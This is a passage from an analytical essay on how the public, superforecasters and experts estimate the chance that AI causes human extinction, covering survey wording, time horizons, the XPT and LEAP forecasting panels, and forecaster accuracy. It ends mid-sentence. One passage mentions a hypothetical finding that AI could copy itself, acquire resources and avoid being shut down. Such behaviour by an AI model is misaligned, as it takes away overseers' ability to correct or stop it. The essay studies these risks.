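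Long-range forecasts may also differ from short-range ones because nobody will check them for decades. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. A steep rise from estimates for 2030 to estimates for 2100 could therefore partly reflect people speculating more freely about distant dates.

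The forecasts for 2030 are now partly out of date. Participants finished in October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that they underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

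Now that AI is progressing faster, people whose low estimate for 2030 assumed slow progress have reason to raise it. Their estimate for 2100 need not rise by the same factor, because faster progress may bring forward a danger they already expected by then.

### Do people ignore the period, or expect the danger early?

Scope insensitivity is people's tendency to give much the same answer however large the thing they are judging. The scope can be a quantity or, as here, the length of a forecast. In one well-known case, the value people put on preventing the deaths of migratory birds hardly depended on whether 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds would die.

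Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who studies forecasting, tested this by asking about the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that it would fall within three months, and another the chance that it would fall within six, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. Ordinary forecasters said 40% for three months and 41% for six, but at a constant risk, 40% over three months should become 64% over six. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%, close to the 28% that a constant risk would give over six months. The Assad question was an extreme case. In Mellers's other experiments, ordinary forecasters took some account of the period, though not enough.

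*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to a question's scope, including its time frame, among the skills that superforecasters acquired. People who answer a single poll don't get to practice this skill.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, connects the problem to attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. Here, they judge how good a story is instead of how likely the event is within a given period. Tetlock's example is a flood that kills at least 1,000 people somewhere in North America in the next thirty years. Adding that an earthquake causes the flood by breaking a dam makes the event less likely, because other floods no longer count, but makes the story better. Someone asked about AI might likewise picture a machine taking over, judge how believable that seems, and give the same number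 for ten years as for fifty.

The public's estimates of extinction risk from AI rise more slowly after 2050. The XPT's public respondents gave a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100, whereas a constant annual risk would have implied about 2.8% by 2100. Insensitivity to the time horizon could explain this, but so could a belief that AI will be most dangerous before 2050.

Their other answers are some evidence that they did not ignore the period completely, since the median for 2030 was a thousand times lower than for 2050. The size of that difference may be misleading, as it was with Greenberg's medians, but a good number of respondents must have thought that AI was much less dangerous in the short run.

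This also suggests that people don't believe the danger is immediate, as does Rethink Priorities' finding that 66% of respondents said extinction within ten years was not at all likely. People could still believe that the danger will come in the 2030s or 2040s.

The same respondents' medians for extinction from nuclear war were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Taken literally, these imply no risk between 2030 and 2050. People in 2022 had good reason to worry about nuclear war in the near future, but hardly anyone can have believed that it would then become impossible for twenty years. It is much more likely that respondents paid little attention to the period or rounded to 1%. The later medians for AI are also 1% and 2%, so I think the same habits probably explain most of the flattening there too.

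A split-sample experiment could settle this. Researchers would ask separate groups about the next ten, fifty and hundred years, with some people in each group answering about AI and others about asteroids. If people overlook the length of the period, answers should vary little across the groups for both threats, but if they expect the danger from AI to come early, only the answers about AI should vary little. Afterwards, everyone could answer for the other two periods and revise their first answer. *Cognitive Biases*, a set of course notes on forecasting, recommends a similar check, in which forecasters try several time horizons and see whether their results are consistent. Researchers should also keep the first answers, because those are the ones to compare with a poll that names only one period.

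## What do people say when the question does not mention AI?

Most of the surveys described so far named AI in the question, so the answers can't show whether people would have thought of AI as an extinction risk on their own. Researchers call these prompted answers. To get unprompted answers, they ask what could cause human extinction and let people write whatever comes to mind. Polls that offer a list of threats are somewhere in between, because they mention AI but don't single it out.

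Whether a question mentions AI can make a large difference to the answers. In December 2025, 75% of people in Britain told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in Britain to write down three likely causes of human extinction, and about 9% mentioned AI. Naming AI in the question can't explain the whole gap, because AI was in the news more by late 2025 and "a threat to humanity" is broader than extinction.

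### The same open question, five times

The Existential Risk Observatory has the longest series of unprompted answers. It asks people to name three possible causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts them as aware of the risk from AI if they name AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers". "Technology" doesn't count. Each wave has surveyed roughly 300 American adults recruited through Prolific.

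The share of respondents who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026. With samples this small, the rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, but the other three rises are probably too large to be. The share rose by more than a percentage point a month just after ChatGPT came out, by less than half a point a month until the end of 2025, and by more than a point a month again in 2026. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about "rogue AI" caused the latest rise.

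*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the study behind the first figure, carried out by Alexia Georgiadis for the Observatory. The study had 500 participants in the US and the Netherlands, in ten groups of 50. About 11% of the Dutch participants mentioned AI, compared with 7% of the Americans. Only three of the ten groups saw Dutch news items, so the 11% is probably 16 or 17 people, and the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance.

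Participants also estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century, and their mean answer was 13.5%. Only about 8% of the whole sample had mentioned AI when they listed the three likeliest causes of extinction. Even if all of them then answered 100%, everyone else must have averaged about 6%. So people who hadn't listed AI still gave it a substantial probability, on average, when asked about it directly. The Existential Risk Observatory later wrote that many respondents "would just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they didn't see the risk at all. It considers the open question a better measure for this reason, though the two measures usually showed similar trends.

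Each participant then read an article or watched a video about the dangers of AI and answered again. On average, 40% mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before, and the mean probability rose to 20.3%. The participants could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and no comparison group read about something else. But the result suggests that a single news item can lead many people to list AI, at least for a few minutes, so answers to an open question will depend heavily on that week's news.

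Answers to list questions also change with the news. YouGov found that the share of people in Britain who picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 43% in January 2022 to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the shares for the other threats hardly changed. This reaction was fairly sensible, since the invasion presumably made nuclear war more likely.

### How much the 34% can tell us

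The Observatory doesn't think the 34% means much in isolation. Some participants clearly don't take the questions seriously, and others contradict themselves. The coding rule is also rough. It counts people who write "computers" because they fear a cyberattack as aware of AI risk, but not people who write "technology" and mean AI.

The sample may be a bigger problem. A commenter on Otto's post warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory doesn't report any weighting to correct for this. YouGov found that concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives since 2023, so a mostly liberal sample would probably show a steeper rise than the country as a whole.

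YouGov's American polls give another reason to doubt the level of the Observatory's figures. In August 2025, 16% of Americans picked AI from a list of threats, and in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a September poll with the same list, 12% did. The drop is about as large as chance could produce, and the September question came after ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world. A few months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list. Seeing AI on a list should make people more likely to name it, yet YouGov's percentages were lower. Part of the explanation is that YouGov's respondents picked only about two threats each, while the Observatory asked for three. But much of the difference probably comes from who answered. The Observatory's series is therefore better evidence that awareness is rising than of how many Americans are aware.

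The 24% figure may understate awareness, because people can have heard about the risk from AI and still think three other threats are likelier. When commenters raised this, the Observatory replied that it wouldn't affect the results much, because very few people have three other serious worries about extinction. But another commenter argued that if a quarter of the public puts AI in its top three, many more must have heard of the danger, so the work of raising awareness is nearly done.

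### Writing a threat down or picking it from a list

Rethink Priorities' British survey is more reliable than the Observatory's because it had 1,452 respondents and the researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, education, vote and other traits. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting. The results can be compared with YouGov (2023), which asked people in Britain to pick up to three threats from a list.

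| Threat | Picked from a list (YouGov, 2023) | Written down unprompted (Rethink Priorities, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

Nearly everyone in the open survey named three threats, which makes it hard to believe the Observatory's claim that few people have three other worries. YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two, and this difference explains why a larger share of people named climate change, pandemics and asteroids in the open survey. A smaller share named nuclear war, mainly because many people just wrote "war". In total, 75% named some kind of war or weapon of mass destruction.

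That explanation does not apply to AI, yet its share was about half as large as when it was on the list. Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, whereas they can see from a pollster's list that it is an acceptable answer. The year between the surveys probably does not explain the difference, because AI was hardly a less familiar topic in 2024 than in 2023.

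### What rankings leave out

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42% of adults chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. The survey took place a few months after ChatGPT's release, so these figures may not reflect current opinion, but AI was still far behind nuclear war and climate change on YouGov's lists in 2025.

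Asking people to choose only the most likely cause of human extinction leaves out those who see AI as a serious risk but not the most likely cause. If everyone ranked AI second, it would score zero. In the same survey, 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within fifty years, so at least 18% held this view but did not choose AI as the most likely cause.

AI can also rise in the ranking without the public becoming more pessimistic about humanity's survival. In Britain, the share who picked AI from YouGov's list of threats was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. AI was the only threat whose share rose between the 2022 and 2023 polls. But people were no more likely in 2023 than a year earlier to expect human extinction within their lifetime, and only around one in ten did.

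As with YouGov's list in August 2025, party differences in these rankings may only reflect who chose climate change. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI in the American survey of 2023. In the British survey of 2024, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, which puzzled the researchers because the party's manifesto hadn't mentioned it. Their best guess was that Reform voters mention AI more because they are much less likely to mention climate change, which leaves room for another answer.

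### Why naming a cause raises its estimate

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, Americans were more likely to say they were concerned about human extinction when asked about a specific cause. Early in the poll, before any particular threat was mentioned, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about its end in general, but at least 23% of respondents said they were concerned about the first and not the second.

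A frightening lead-in doesn't seem to have caused this. A few days earlier, YouGov had asked about AI right after a question that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The new poll dropped that lead-in and listed AI with eight other threats, and 46% were concerned both times.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If A is the event in question and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is

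P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. The crucial assumption is that a broad description, such as "extinction from any cause", has at most as much support as its parts have when somebody spells them out. Hardly anyone who reads "any cause" will go through engineered diseases, asteroids and AI one by one, so some of the evidence never comes to mind. Brenner and Koehler call the broad description an implicit disjunction and the spelled-out list an explicit one. Going from the first to the second is known as "unpacking".

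If the question described ways people might survive, such as living in remote settlements or shutting the AI down in time, estimates of extinction should be lower. Tversky and Koehler also found that the distortion was smaller when people judged frequencies, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count.

In some later experiments, unpacking an event into poor examples lowered people's probability estimates. "Extinction from killer robots, zombies or any other cause" might well get a lower estimate than "extinction from any cause", because the examples make the idea seem ridiculous.

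### When the causes add up to more than the total

Suppose someone's mind assigns a support of 5 to "extinction from any cause by 2100" and 95 to "humanity survives". The person will put the chance of extinction at 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. A researcher then asks about five causes separately. The support is 3 for nuclear war, 2 each for AI, pandemics and climate change, and 1 for asteroids. If the support for the alternative is still 95 each time, the person will put the chance of extinction from AI at 2 / (2 + 95), or about 2%.

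| Question | Support | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5 | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 3 | 3% |
| AI | 2 | 2% |
| Pandemic | 2 | 2% |
| Climate change | 2 | 2% |
| Asteroid | 1 | 1% |
| Five causes added together | 10 | 10% |

If the causes don't overlap, their probabilities can't add up to more than the total. This person could fix the contradiction by halving the estimate for every cause, which would lower AI to 1%, or by raising the total to 10% and leaving AI at 2%. We can't tell from the answers which is better. The separate estimates may be too high because each question made one danger vivid, or the 5% total may be too low because the person forgot about pandemics. So we can't assume that the unprompted answer is more accurate than the prompted one.

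Some of the excess may also be legitimate double counting. If an AI designs a disease that kills everyone, a respondent could reasonably include that in the estimates for both AI and pandemics. Careful survey designers would tell respondents where to count such cases.

Real surveys come close to this pattern. In the XPT's public survey, the medians were 2% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 5% for all causes together. That leaves one percentage point for everything else, though medians from separate questions needn't add up. The same effect may help explain why Rethink Priorities' median for AI alone in June 2023 was three times an earlier survey's median for all causes.

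Answers also depend on how researchers divide up a list. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave car mechanics a list of reasons why a car might not start. The mechanics' estimates of how likely a particular fault was depended on whether the list spelled out its components. People who know little about a subject also tend to start by spreading probability evenly over the options, which psychologists call partition dependence. Asked which cause would be responsible for human extinction, someone with no idea might give AI 20% on a list of five causes and 9% on a list of eleven. Splitting AI into "AI weapons" and "AI that escapes control" would probably raise its total.

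The way answers are grouped can change the ranking. In the British open survey, climate change came first when nuclear weapons and other kinds of war were counted separately, but war came first when they were counted together.

### Which question suits which purpose

An open question is the best way to find out whether people bring up the danger of AI unprompted, and whether months of news coverage have had any effect. It is also useful to do the reverse, naming AI and seeing whether people mention extinction. When YouGov asked people in Britain in 2023 what first came to mind about AI, 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential and 52% of everyday effects such as those on jobs.

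Lists and rankings are better for comparing threats than direct questions in separate polls, because everyone sees the same options and has to choose between them. About a quarter of Americans told YouGov that climate change was likely to cause human extinction, and Jain reports that 27% of voters said the same of AI. The two threats look about equally serious in those polls, but climate change got almost three times as many picks as AI on YouGov's list in September 2025.

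Direct questions measure how many people will agree that AI is dangerous once somebody has raised the subject, which is often what a government needs to know. In 2023, when 17% of people in Britain picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, 64% thought the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. YouGov had found a larger gap for bees in January 2022, when only 16% thought bees dying out was among the most likely causes of human extinction, but 72% wanted the government to prepare for it.

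One survey could include all three formats if the open question came first, then the list, then the direct question, since people can't forget that AI is an option once they have seen it. Researchers could then see how many of the people who left AI out of their first answer picked it from the list, and what probability they gave it when asked about AI by name.

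## How do public estimates compare with those of experts and superforecasters?

When people answer in percentages, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%. This is limited evidence that the public holds a moderate view, because the superforecasters and specialists worked on the question for months, while the public answered it in a survey. On some related questions, the public is more pessimistic than both groups or more optimistic than both.

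### Four months of argument

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned that title by giving unusually accurate answers over a year or two in earlier tournaments organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Typical questions were who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. Only about 30 specialised in AI, so the 3% is the median of 29 people, while the 0.38% is the median of 88.

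In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Before the forecasting began, the institute spent about six months on the definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

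In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

The two groups agreed more about how capable AI would become than about its effects. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance. Participants who worried less about extinction tended to expect that regulation would work, that people would decline to use dangerous systems, and that researchers would succeed in aligning AI with human values.

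### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Most forecasting tournaments reward people for being right. That can't work for extinction by 2100, so for all questions about dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing good forecasters into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions would earn larger prizes. They hoped people would expect the other group to think hard about the question, and would therefore do the same.

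Rewarding people for matching each other's answers could also produce careless estimates. Suppose three people win money only if they give the same estimate of how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, the other two can only match that person by doing it too.

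This argument assumes that people who work through the question will reach the same answer, which is doubtful for AI. The XPT's participants spent far more effort on it than most people ever will, and the specialists' median estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

A forecaster who knows something the others don't also has a reason to ignore it. To address this, Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Such teams are a good solution for facts that people can look up, but perhaps not for a specialist's intuition about how AI systems behave.

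Reciprocal scoring has done well on questions with known answers. In a randomised experiment by Karger and colleagues, people scored on how well they predicted one another's forecasts were as accurate as people scored against the real outcome. Both groups were more accurate than a control group that had no reward for accuracy. But if a whole profession shares a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it, and only the real outcome can reveal the error.

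In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the median forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Hadshar and the institute report that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth of each group who did this best, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists. The public's 2% is more than 20 times the superforecasters' figure and about 8 times the specialists'.

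This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. Only five AI specialists were in that top fifth. The superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may already know what their friends think. Karger and colleagues also found that participants who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Misjudging other people's opinions would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

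### Where the public stands

| Question | Public | Superforecasters | Experts | The public is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) | Between the two |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war by 2100 | 2% | 0.07% | 0.5% (nuclear specialists) | More pessimistic than both |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 6% (all experts) | Between the two |
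| Year in which humans go extinct | 2500 | 15,000 | 6261 (all experts) | More pessimistic than both |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 35% | 70% | 62% (AI experts) | More optimistic than both |

The first four rows are medians from 2022, and the last comes from the LEAP panel in 2026.

The public's 2% for AI is close to the specialists' 3%, but the estimates for nuclear war make it doubtful that the two groups see AI in the same way. Members of the public gave AI and nuclear war the same probability. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and the AI specialists' figure for AI was six times the nuclear specialists' figure for nuclear war. If many people write 1% or 2% for any frightening but unlikely event, the public's estimate would be lower than the specialists' for AI and higher for nuclear war,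 even if people hadn't compared the two threats.

The public also expected a much earlier end for humanity. In a summary written with Bridget Williams, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median estimate of the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, compared with 135 billion for the experts and 500 billion for the superforecasters. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take about 70 years. For humanity to last until 2500 with so few births, the average would have to fall to about 19 million a year. Respondents seem more likely to have answered the two questions without comparing them than to have imagined such a decline, but the institute didn't ask for their reasons.

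Unlike the public, the experts and superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to fall after this century. If the risk stayed constant, the experts' 6% by 2100 would make extinction more likely than not by about 2900, and the superforecasters' 1% would do so by about 7400. Both groups gave much later dates. The public's 5% would imply a date of around 3080, but the public gave 2500, as if they expected the danger to grow. These are medians of answers to separate questions, so the comparison is rough.

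We can't tell how much of the gap is due to preparation. The public respondents didn't debate the questions with teammates or write explanations, and they may have spent a minute or two on each question. Since four months of debate didn't bring the experts and superforecasters together, a similar debate might not have changed the public's median much either. But people's first hour of thinking about the question probably affects their estimates more than their hundredth. All the tournament's participants had already thought about it for at least an hour, and most members of the public probably hadn't. Researchers could measure the effect of preparation by inviting a random half of a public sample to spend a weekend discussing the question, then comparing their answers with the other half's.

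The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. About half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters also dropped out. A more typical group of AI researchers might have given a figure lower than 3%.

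How the public compares with experts and superforecasters also depends on the answer format. The public's later median, given in a different format, was 1 in 30 million. That is more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%, and would make the public look far less worried than either group. But the superforecasters and experts answered in percentages, so only the public's 2% should be compared with their figures.

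### What the newer panel found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, begun in 2025, that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public for their forecasts. Unlike the institute's earlier XPT, LEAP lets researchers compare the three groups' answers over several years.

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked the panel about catastrophes from any cause and catastrophes due to AI. As in the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel had to assume that AI progress up to 2030 would be either slow, with AI a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

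The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, the typical expert attributed about 30% of the total to AI. If that 30% corresponds to a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, the total is roughly 7%. Other causes then account for about 5 percentage points in both scenarios, so the experts seem to have treated AI mostly as an additional danger that doesn't make the others much bigger or smaller. Some disagreed, arguing that AI is becoming so entangled with every other threat that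 it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

The XPT's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming anything about AI progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower estimate, 10%, even for a world of rapid progress. The XPT's specialists answered before ChatGPT came out, so if the two panels had been alike, LEAP's later panel should have been at least as worried. The XPT's specialists probably just happened to be an unusually worried group.

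The institute's summary of Wave 9 omits the public's and superforecasters' medians on these catastrophe questions but includes them for a much smaller disaster. The panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people, as a single airliner crash could, or cause $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

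So the superforecasters were the most pessimistic group about this smaller disaster, even though those in the XPT were the least worried about extinction. They don't seem to think AI is safe. They expect cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, but probably doubt that these could kill everyone. This is similar to the argument in the XPT that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

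The public's estimate of only 35% is harder to explain. Many people may not have known about accidents and attacks that have already come close to the threshold, or they may have expected AI to improve slowly. Some may also have avoided extreme answers, which would explain why, in the table comparing the groups, the public's percentages are higher than the superforecasters' for the rarest events and lower for the most likely one. The 35% is probably a better guide to what people think than the 2%, because a percentage scale works well in that range. It suggests that the public is less worried than specialists about the accidents that specialists consider likely.

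Wave 8 asked about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes this as the first question from the original 2025 wave that the panel has answered again. Repeating it should show whether opinion is changing, but "overall impact" covers cures for diseases as well as disasters, so someone could expect AI to transform society by 2040 and still think the chance of extinction is tiny.

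### Who saw the progress coming

The main argument for trusting superforecasters is that they have a record of accurate forecasts, while most experts have never had their forecasts scored. Experts may also have chosen their field because they already believed it was important or dangerous. But superforecasters earned their record mostly by forecasting politics and economics about a year ahead.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 XPT questions, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The public sample did far worse. The institute put the public sample's accuracy 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, roughly the gap between an average participant and one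 in the bottom 3%.

The experts did better on AI. The institute looked at four AI results and the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
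| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability on average. The superforecasters made up for this on other questions. For example, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were less so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. General scepticism about new technology among the superforecasters would produce this pattern, since it would make their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

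The 38 questions also weren't a very hard test. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A person can do well on such questions by always expecting things to stay the same, but that habit would be a serious weakness in a forecast about AI.

The superforecasters' low expectations for AI probably reflected more than chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both guessed far too low at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

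The same thing happened on LEAP. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters, for instance, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

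Todd forecast faster progress than most, but even those forecasts were too low. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by its AI.

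Some forecasts were more accurate, including the one-year forecasts examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. People who follow AI closely can apparently predict a year of progress fairly well, although every large error was again an underestimate.

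Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment so far. The superforecasters had been wrong about how capable AI would become, but their estimates of extinction risk also depend on how AI affects the world, and events haven't yet contradicted their expectations about that.

### From AI progress to extinction

If superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction because they expected slow progress, they should now raise them. The survey after the XPT gives a rough idea of how much. Among its respondents, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%.

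So a superforecaster who became certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 might raise their estimate from about 0.2% to 1%. This is a large change, but it hardly narrows the relative gap between the groups. The specialists' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from what people think will happen after AGI arrives.

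The institute later ran a project to find the source of the disagreement. Its 22 participants were split evenly between a worried group, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and sceptics, whose median was 0.1%. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%.

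If only AI of this kind could cause the catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. For the worried group, the second number is 25% divided by 88%, or about 28%. For the sceptics, it is 0.1% divided by 90%, or about 0.11%. Even if someone judged the first number perfectly, we could not infer how well they judge the second.

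The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' estimates closer. They expected even the best of these to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics would raise their estimate only from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The XPT's results agree with this. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Karger also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were very similar. If the two groups expect much the same things in the next few years, events in that period can't show which group is right.

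However, the sceptics in the later project put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 30%, close to the worried group's 40%. Very bad outcomes included extinction, but also a fall of half or more in the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. Much of the two groups' disagreement was therefore about when things might go wrong. People who expected the danger to be centuries away have more reason to reconsider after the last two years than people who thought AI would never be dangerous.

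The superforecasters' 0.38% now looks too low, since it relied partly on an expectation of slow AI progress. The AI specialists predicted AI progress better, which is a reason to take them seriously on questions that depend on AI's capabilities. But their 3% comes from 29 people, many of whom probably came to the subject because they were already worried. An estimate between 1% and 3% would take account of both problems, though both groups could be wrong by much more than that.

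The public's 2% falls inside that range, but this doesn't mean the public is good at forecasting extinction. The public sample did much worse than either group on the short-run questions. LEAP's public respondents also underestimated AI progress about as badly as the superforecasters did, so predicting AI progress better can't explain why the public's extinction estimate is higher than the superforecasters'.

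For some decisions, it doesn't matter much which group is right. The institute asked the XPT's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each, even though one group thought AI extinction about eight times as likely as the other did.

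## Do experts' answers also depend on how the question is put?

Experts' answers also change with the wording of a question, though by much less than the public's, at least in the ways tested so far. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts runs among people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts randomly assigns these researchers to different versions of a question.

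### Three versions of the extinction question

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took the survey, and nearly all of them answered one of three questions about extinction. One asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked the same about human inability to control future advanced AI. The last repeated the general question with a limit of 100 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

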